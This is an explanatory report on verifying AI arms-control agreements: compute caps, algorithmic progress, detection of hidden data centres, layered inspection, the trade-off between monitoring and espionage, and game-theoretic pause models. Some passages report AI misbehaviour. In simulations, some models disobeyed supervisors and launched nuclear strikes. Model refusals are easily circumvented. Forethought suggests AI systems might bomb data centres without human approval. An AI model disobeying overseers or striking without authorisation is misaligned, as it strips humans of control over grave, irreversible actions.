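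Both are hard to achieve. Dangerous capabilities may appear as a by-product of general improvements to a model, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Refusals are unreliable because users keep finding ways around them, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

Rivals would have to verify that every American system they knew about was safe in this sense and that there were no others. Patell and Guest regard both as extremely difficult. Hardware-enabled guarantees might help with systems that run on protected chips, but they would not cover a secret data centre with older chips.

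An AI system could also help a state attack without taking part in the attack. Suppose a system refuses all weapons work but invents a much better sensor for medical scanners. Engineers might use the same sensor to find a rival's submarines, whose nuclear missiles would then no longer deter an attack. To rule this out, the guarantee would have to cover any research with a possible military use, which would also block much useful science.

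AI systems already help to build their successors, so a guarantee for today's model is worth little if that model can help develop one without it. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help build a successor only if the successor had the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make such a rule last through many generations. If it did last, people might be unable to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong, and someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

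The guarantee could instead apply to the weapons. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Even an imperfect one might reassure a rival if it worked well in defence and would probably fail in a first strike. The nearest existing example is the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, which can stop an officer from firing without permission but does not restrain the government that holds the codes.

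## The case that AI cannot be capped like a weapon

The proposals to limit chips, agents and data centres borrow a method from arms control, in which states declare what they own, let rivals count it, and keep the total under a ceiling. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call this a category error in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy published in July. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons, and that states compete over it by building up their supply of chips, factories, electricity and skilled people.

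### A weapon or an industry

Dodge and Hochberg point out that people could use a single model for legal work, phishing emails and protein design, all on the same day. An inspector who counted the chips at breakfast and again at night would get the same number. A ceiling on battleships also cost civilians very little and saved their governments money. A ceiling on AI chips would hold back hospitals, banks and laboratories as well as armies, so a government would give up more by complying and have more reason to cheat. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the category argument, which they then edited.)

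History gives this objection some support. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reviews technologies that strengthen armed forces without being weapons themselves. No international agreement has restricted the automation of processes, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War, for example in guided munitions and missile defence. States do coordinate their use of radio frequencies, through a body founded in 1865, but every radio user benefits from avoiding interference, and the coordination did not require anyone to give up radios.

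Looking inside the models would not help much at present. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which all five language models tested escalated simulated international crises. In a later study of twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Such behaviour is not visible in a model's weights, and researchers have not yet agreed on methods for interpreting them. This is a serious problem for rules about how models behave, but much less so for a limit on chips, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what any model would do.

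AI chips are physical objects, and only a few factories make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that governments could track every new AI chip to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, since only those few factories would have to stop.

Dodge and Hochberg rely partly on the same facts. They want the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access that Western and allied countries control, and they cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. But an export ban also depends on officials knowing where the chips go. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review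 of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services.

These leaks would also weaken a treaty, though a treaty could give inspectors access to the buyer's data centres, which an export ban does not. A ban, however, doesn't need China's agreement. Both options require counting chips, so the category objection is weaker as a claim about what inspectors can count than as a claim about the burden a ceiling would impose. Nobody can tell military chips from civilian ones by looking at them, so a ceiling has to cover both.

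IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German essay on arms control for AI weapons, questions whether physical form matters as much as the sceptics think. The United States and Russia chose only part of their most important nuclear weapons for mutual inspection, and other nuclear-armed states allow no such inspections. The essay sees a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than the nature of software, and suggests that states submit only their riskiest models for testing. That would work only if states chose honestly, because a state could submit its second most dangerous model and conceal the most dangerous one.

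### Who gains from a ceiling

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants arms control for AI because it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, and would catch up while others slowed down. They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They compare this with the Versailles Treaty, which Germany violated openly while the other parties lacked the will to respond.

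Whether a ceiling helps the side that is behind depends on the terms of the ceiling. Suppose state A has 100,000 chips and state B has 40,000. If each may own up to 100,000, A has to stop adding chips while B can more than double its stock. If both freeze at their present numbers, A keeps its lead of five to two. The naval treaty of 1922 likewise set unequal limits, with Japan accepting three-fifths of the American tonnage. B might refuse such terms. If it accepted them, it could still narrow the gap by copying A's training methods.

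The argument about courts is strongest against promises that only domestic authorities can check. A limit on chips depends less on Chinese courts because foreign inspectors could count the chips, though only the ones they knew about.

Dodge and Hochberg also warn that joint institutions can spread the technology they are meant to control. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, countries received nuclear materials and training for civilian use, and some of this ended up in weapons programmes. The warning applies to agreements that share chips or research, which an agreement that only counted chips would not have to do.

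### When the same chips do more

A ceiling on computing power works only while computing power is a fair measure of what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, which is known as algorithmic progress. Suppose the number needed halves every eight months. Then

operations needed after t months = operations needed today × ½^(t/8)

The table applies this to the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty.

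| Months from now | Operations needed for a model that takes 10²⁴ today | What a fixed cap of 10²⁴ permits, in today's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 8 | 5 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 24 | 1.25 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 48 | 1.6 × 10²² | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

After two years, a developer who obeyed the cap could train a model that would take eight times the permitted operations to train today. If models became dangerous at the level that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the cap would start a hundredfold below that level, but the gap would close in about 53 months. A limit on chips would weaken in the same way. At the speed in the earlier examples, the 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of such progress, they could produce an equally capable model in about seven and a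 half months.

The computing power used to train a model is already an uneven guide to its capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. California, New York and Illinois apply their AI laws to developers above that threshold, so most of these models would not by themselves bring a developer under those laws.

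New OpenAI figures on pretraining loss suggest that AI progress may have become faster. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model that has completed the first stage of training predicts the next piece of text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast.

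OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that published the data, reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that OpenAI's models showed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once the loss was below 0.8. A fall from 0.91 to 0.8 would have taken five years at the earlier pace, but takes about eight and a half months at the recent one.

Developers can lower a model's loss by using more computing power, which a compute cap would restrict, so a fall in loss does not by itself show that a cap is failing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If so, a fixed cap would lose its value sooner.

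gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a less alarming explanation on the LessWrong forum. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power within a few months. On this account much of the jump was catching up, which a company can do only once. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have included it.

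Other measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes a METR note of 5 December on why two broader indices of capability have stayed on trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem. So it is too early to say that the operations needed for a given capability are now falling seven times as fast. But even at the slower rate in the table, a ten-year treaty with a fixed cap would fail.

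### Measuring the model instead

OpenAI wants developers to use pretraining loss as a shared safety measure. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains, each company would adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and promise not to cross the next one until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. A more efficient training method would not make such a limit outdated, because the limit would apply to the result of training.

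Kaplan objects mainly that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks such as writing code. This stage can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as IT之家 reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

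| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit on total operations would at least count the operations used for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites Anthropic's warning that developers held back in pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the delay to look for better ways to train.

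Loss is also hard to compare between companies because, as thezvi notes, it changes with the training data and with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces for the model. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company.

These measures come closer to what rivals fear than a count of operations does. But a foreign government would need access to the model or the company to check them, while it can learn something about a rival's chips from factories, sales records and satellites. States may therefore have to choose between a limit on operations, which they can verify but which means less every year, and a more meaningful limit that depends on much closer cooperation.

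### Lower thresholds and limits on research

The parties could keep a compute cap meaningful by lowering it. In the worked example, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²³ after two years. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that thresholds must come down as training methods improve. But each reduction would bring smaller companies and university laboratories under the rules and give inspectors more places to watch.

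The parties also would not know how far to lower the threshold, because the best methods are trade secrets. If the operations needed had halved every four months rather than every eight, they would have fallen by a factor of 64 after two years instead of 8, and the new threshold would be eight times too high. A rival with a secret breakthrough would have no reason to point this out. Experts also disagree about where the threshold should start. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which set a threshold for a ban. These thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a difference equal to more than six years of progress if the operations needed halve every eight months.

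Another option is to slow the progress itself, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods. Even imperfect limits would help. If they stretched the halving time from eight months to sixteen, a two-year-old cap would permit models worth 2.8 times its nominal level instead of eight times, and the hundredfold gap would last almost nine years.

Research bans would be very hard to verify, though. Developing a better algorithm may take only an idea, some code and a few experiments on a small number of chips. Inspectors could not watch this work as they could watch the construction of a missile silo, and once someone had found the algorithm, no penalty could make people forget it. A research ban is therefore a conduct pledge, even when its purpose is to protect a capability limit.

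Monitoring researchers might help, because governments could notice if many well-known ones stopped publishing and took jobs that nobody would describe. Only two of the eight proposals, both by MIRI researchers, include monitoring where researchers work. Such monitoring would also become less informative as AI does more of the research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave estimates of how much time research bans could gain to future work.

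### Looking for undeclared data centres

A ceiling also fails if a state keeps a stock of undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, making sure new chips go to declared sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the third task to fail first as thresholds fall, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

They estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. Such a site draws roughly 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which large chillers or rows of cooling towers usually remove. The chips could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. The table combines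 their description of smaller sites with the training times from the earlier examples.

| H100s at the site | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months | 79 years |

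How useful this is depends on the threshold. If states banned runs above 10²⁶ operations, any single site too small for satellites to find would need more than nine and a half months to break the rule. If the ban were set at 10²⁴, a site just below the detection limit could break it in a little over three days. Algorithmic progress also makes the search harder. After two years at the rate in the example, 1,250 chips could do in nine and a half months what takes 10,000 today, and satellites might well miss them.

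Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10,000-chip figure from a single study by Joshua Clymer. His automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show the size below which detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten list this among their limitations and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the public research suggests.

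Electricity records could reveal sites that satellites miss, but lowering the power threshold greatly increases the number of sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Fifty teams of inspectors, each checking one site a day, would need at most 27 days to cover the sites above 10 megawatts and 200 to 600 days to cover those above 0.1 megawatts. They would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, which draw power steadily as data centres do.

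Sales records are another way to put an upper limit on how many chips a state could be hiding. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is 5 percent of the total, but it would be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. Tracing the owners also does not reveal where the chips are. Epoch has located data centres holding only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

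All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state were, others could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site near the upper end would be hard to conceal. Better methods of training across many sites would make the size of any one site less important.

The search might at least become easier with time. If governments controlled all new production, they would have to find the undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began. A hidden stock could not grow after that and would shrink as chips failed, so its owner would have a few years to use it.

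### Six layers of checks

No single method is reliable, so Baker and colleagues propose six that work in largely different ways. Their report draws on 18 expert interviews and covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | What it would do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip runs, for confidential analysis | Clearest view of the work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
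| Network taps | Record the data that chips exchange | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Show whether declared work accounts for what the chips did | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
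| Interviews | Look for contradictions in what staff say | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | May need no cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance on its own. For now, a determined state could probably get around the first three, so an early agreement would rely mostly on people.

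Suppose each of the six layers has a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent. But taps and sensors work only where they have been installed, and a secret site could use older chips without security features. If only the last three layers can reveal the site, the chance falls to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. If the site's staff are few and completely loyal, whistleblower programmes and interviews fail too, leaving only the 40 percent chance that an intelligence agency finds it.

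Whether 78 percent is good enough depends on how states treat the remaining risk. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear verification that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. That advice is sensible where one missed site would do limited harm, but a government would find it hard to follow if it believed a single hidden training run could decide the contest.

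### When better monitoring is better spying

Better detection may expose hidden sites but also make an agreement less acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

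In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this episode to introduce a problem he expects with AI. He considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training. Daley thinks both might want such an agreement if neither expected a small lead to last. A leader that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join, which is close to Dodge and Hochberg's view of the American position.

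As Coe and Vaynman found with earlier weapons, access that reveals a violation can also expose other secrets. Daley adds that AI can draw more out of the information once inspectors have collected it. Suppose a state reports only the total hours its chips work each month. The figure stays near five million, rises to seven million for three months, and then drops back. A rival could guess that a large training run has just ended and that a new model is coming. The rival might also learn how fast the state could mobilise its computers in a crisis by comparing the figures with power use, job advertisements and satellite pictures. It could store the data and analyse it again with next year's models.

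Daley describes how these problems feed each other:

1. A state fears what its rival could learn from monitoring, so it provides less data.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Politicians and officials who oppose the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

Better analysis might help at the second step, but it would also let the rival infer more from the same data. A technically stronger monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

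Measurement alone cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a secret training run the monitors must be able to find, and how quickly.

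His main demand is what he calls filterability, which means that it must be technically possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else the monitor might learn. The inspected state should be able to check for itself what the equipment collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets.

Even a device that answered only yes or no to whether a run was below a threshold could fail to meet this demand if the rival could choose the threshold each time. Ten answers would be enough to find a number between 1 and 1,000, because each answer halves the range. Daley therefore wants engineers to test what a system reveals after many questions and in combination with other data. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but notes that it does not show filterability would hold across a whole agreement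 against a hostile state. No filter could affect what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

The loop should be weaker where monitors only count chips than where they check what the chips are running. Daley thinks it is reasonable to monitor training compute for now, but not permanently, partly because models can gain abilities by using more computing power on each answer, without a new training run. As the count becomes a poorer measure of capability, monitors will need to look more closely at the work, and the fear of spying will grow.

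Daley hopes only to slow the loop. He wants experts from both countries to test monitoring systems together before their governments take fixed positions. He thinks agreed methods and openly stated margins of error would make it harder for opponents to invent new technical doubts whenever a deal came close. An international group of scientists did something similar for nuclear testing, spending two decades developing methods that negotiators later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Negotiators working on AI will not have that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. Panda also wants the technical work to start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

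## Whether a warning would come in time

Testing monitoring systems early, as Daley and Panda propose, could shorten detection time. A government also needs to know how long the forbidden work would take its rival and how quickly the government itself could respond. On the best current figures, a warning could come with years to spare or too late, depending on what the violator has to do first.

### Build time

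A state that keeps its chips needs the least time. In the earlier examples, 100,000 H100s took 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI lists a data centre that had the computing power of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, enough to finish the same run in under ten days. It also finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. After two more doublings, the run would take about two and a half days.

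Passing a threshold number of operations may not be enough to threaten a rival. A follower that breaks a pause to catch up with the leader also has to do research, and Gan's main example allows 12 months for this research.

Past smuggling gives a rough idea of how fast a state could gather chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. Spread evenly over three years, that is about 18,000 a month. At that rate, collecting 100,000 would take five and a half months, and the training run would take another month. An agreement that tracked new chips should slow the collecting.

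Making new chips could take only months if an idle plant were available, but Scher and colleagues expect it would take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the supply chain.

### Detection time

Detection could be quick at declared sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who worked beside the staff, questioned them and checked the hardware. Harack and colleagues want equipment that would allow such checks without exposing secrets, but it is not ready, so an early agreement would depend on how much access the inspectors got.

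Undeclared activity can stay hidden much longer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It published the finding in September 2026, eight to fourteen months after the purchases. That month, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the chips that account for the difference may have been in China for more than two years by then.

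These researchers worked from public records, and intelligence agencies may have known sooner. But indictments and press investigations had turned up fewer than 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, less than half of Epoch's central estimate.

### Response time

Response time is the least certain of the three. Gan considers a leader that responds by restarting its own development, and assumes delays of zero, one and two months. Diplomatic responses have been much slower, as they were to Russia's banned missile and Iran's enrichment.

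Plan A is designed to have the response ready in advance. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, rivals would use kill switches to destroy the computing hardware built since the deal began. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would need messages from the United States. Either country could then respond to a violation within hours.

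Forethought doubts that China would destroy American data centres if the United States cheated. China would lose its own data centres in return, whereas it could keep them by joining the race. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear first strike would therefore also prevent China from punishing the cheating.

Responding would also leave China weaker. Under the plan, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 percent. Each country would keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction, and the United States would have 80 percent of those and China 8 percent. Responding would therefore increase the US advantage from less than two to one to ten to one.

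A few days of hesitation could be too long, so Forethought suggests that AI systems might have to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would be hard to reconcile with what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Another critical essay, *AI 2040*, objects that Plan A contains no decision procedures.

The table combines these figures. It assumes monthly audits at declared sites, eight months to discover undeclared activity, and two months to respond.

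| What the violator does | Build time | Detection time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 declared H100s | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | −2 months |
| Uses the chips it has to catch up with a paused leader | 12 months | 1 month | 2 months | 9 months |
| Secretly gathers 100,000 H100s and then runs 10²⁶ operations | 6.4 months | 8 months | 2 months | −3.6 months |
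| Rebuilds a dismantled chip industry | 10 years or more | 8 months | 2 months | 9 years or more |

The nine months in the second row are available only at the start of a pause.

### A model of a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A follower that started cheating after a year of pause would have four times its original computing power, so it could do its own research at twice the original speed.

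The follower also learns from the leader, which closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. At first, this accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it each month and must close the last part of the gap through its own research. It therefore takes the follower 12 months to close a six-month lead.

The 12 months are an input to the model, and the rate at which they shrink is its result. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) attributes the 12-month figure to the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, which fits the estimated lead.

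### The price of a shorter window

Gan then asks whether both countries would keep paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the one that waits meanwhile gets 0.6. If inspectors expose the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. With q as the chance of exposure, cheating and complying are worth the same when

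3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q = 2.5

which makes q about 32 percent. Suppose inspectors produce m findings a month, on average, for as long as a violation lasts. Their chance of producing at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 percent, m times w has to be 0.383, so

m = 0.383 ÷ w

Halving the window therefore doubles the rate of findings inspectors need. With a 12-month window, they need 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Inspectors would then need 0.087 findings a month, about 2.7 times as many.

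Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 for each unit of m, the number of findings a month. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings a month. That much monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
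|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The turning point comes at month 18.9, although the follower is no closer in capability than when the pause began.

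Even before then, the agreement relies on deterrence and gives little advance assurance. A follower that tried a breakout would be exposed 32 percent of the time and succeed the other 68 percent. To cut its chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### What moves the date

Gan repeats the calculation with other inputs.

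| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal, and 12 months of progress is a decisive lead | 12.4 |
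| The follower has the leader's computing power | Never |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The main example assumes that the leader's own window for cheating stays fixed at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the date is still month 12.4. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow an agreement to begin even with a follower that has as much computing power as the leader, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

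Safety research helps by making compliance safer. If it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, each country gains more by staying in and will pay for more monitoring.

The United States and China may be closer in research speed than the leader and follower in the main example, where the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the United States has received 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. By Gan's square-root rule, China's research would run at about 37 percent of the American speed. In Gan's cases at 27 and 42 percent, the agreement lasts until month 8.0 and month 2.5 respectively, so at 37 percent it would end between those two dates. The comparison is crude, since neither country puts all its chips into one project.

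Plan A would bring the American and Chinese research speeds still closer. The United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent, and China's research would run at about three-quarters of the American speed. Gan's window is already down to six months when China's speed is 71 percent of the American speed, which is too short for an agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring.

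### What the dates mean

Month 18.9 is the last review at which both countries would still prefer the agreement under Gan's assumed values. Gan chose those values for illustration and says no evidence supports them, so the date is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Even before that date, each country would race if it expected the other to.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which may be wrong. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a planned pause of 36 months, the follower pulls ahead. But the leader then restarts with far more computing power and is still the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The window matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

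A more dangerous race can make cheating harder to deter. The chance of catastrophe if both countries race is 40 percent in the game, but 80 percent in the scenario on which Gan bases the physical model. At 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4.

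Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and every finding is public. Monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets, so the model leaves out the conflict between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found at the centre of past arms control.

### How fast the chips multiply

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which is faster than the present trend. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

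That estimate covers only new chips, but a violator could also use old ones. Li found that the total computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold a year, which also means doubling in just under nine months. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year, which means doubling every five and a half months. If agents did most of the research in a breakout, Gan's six months would be about right.

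The parties to an agreement can choose the rate of growth, so the table applies Gan's formula for two equal countries to other rates. It keeps the assumption that 12 months of full-speed progress is a decisive lead.

| Computing power doubles every | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.4 |
| 9 months | 17.1 |
| 12 months | 21.9 |
| 18 months | 31.4 |
| 36 months | 60.2 |
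| Never | No limit |

Plan A's halt is supposed to last five years. Rodriguez and Cox describe tradable compute permits that would limit growth to one doubling a year. According to Forethought, computing power would double every one to three years from 2034. Only the slowest growth in that range, a doubling every three years, would keep this agreement going for five years.

Most of the build-up would come earlier. Forethought calculates that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make such an explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year without this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in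 2040. By Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040. On either estimate, monthly audits and a two-month response would be too slow.

An alternative is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later, but few would agree to destroy chips they had already built. Without more chips, however, developers could no longer rely on larger models whose written reasoning people can read, and might turn to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Algorithmic progress lets the same chips do more, so the window would still shrink, though perhaps more slowly.

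### Renewal dates

If the parties let their chip stocks grow, they cannot set one inspection standard for the life of the agreement. In Gan's main example, if the leader needs two months to restart, inspectors must detect a breach within 10 months at the start of the pause, 6.6 months a year later, and 3.7 months after two years. The agreement could include these deadlines from the beginning, or end before they become too short for inspectors to meet.

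The cost of monitoring may require an even earlier review. With a two-month restart, the main example stops working at month 10.9, so a first review after a year would come too late. At each review, the parties could compare chip growth with their forecast and either pay for more monitoring or slow the growth. They would have to do this before the window closed, because a government that thought its rival could already win a breakout would have little reason to wait for a review.

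### Warning without caps

States could also agree to warn each other without limiting anything, as in the agreement on declaring large training runs that Daley examines in War on the Rocks. IFP, an American think tank, also puts preparation before limits. It wants the US government to monitor foreign computing power, help build a fully verifiable data centre, and use its dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines and checks. Under IFP's plan, if automated AI research later crossed a danger threshold, the government would push companies to move chips and staff into applications or safety work.

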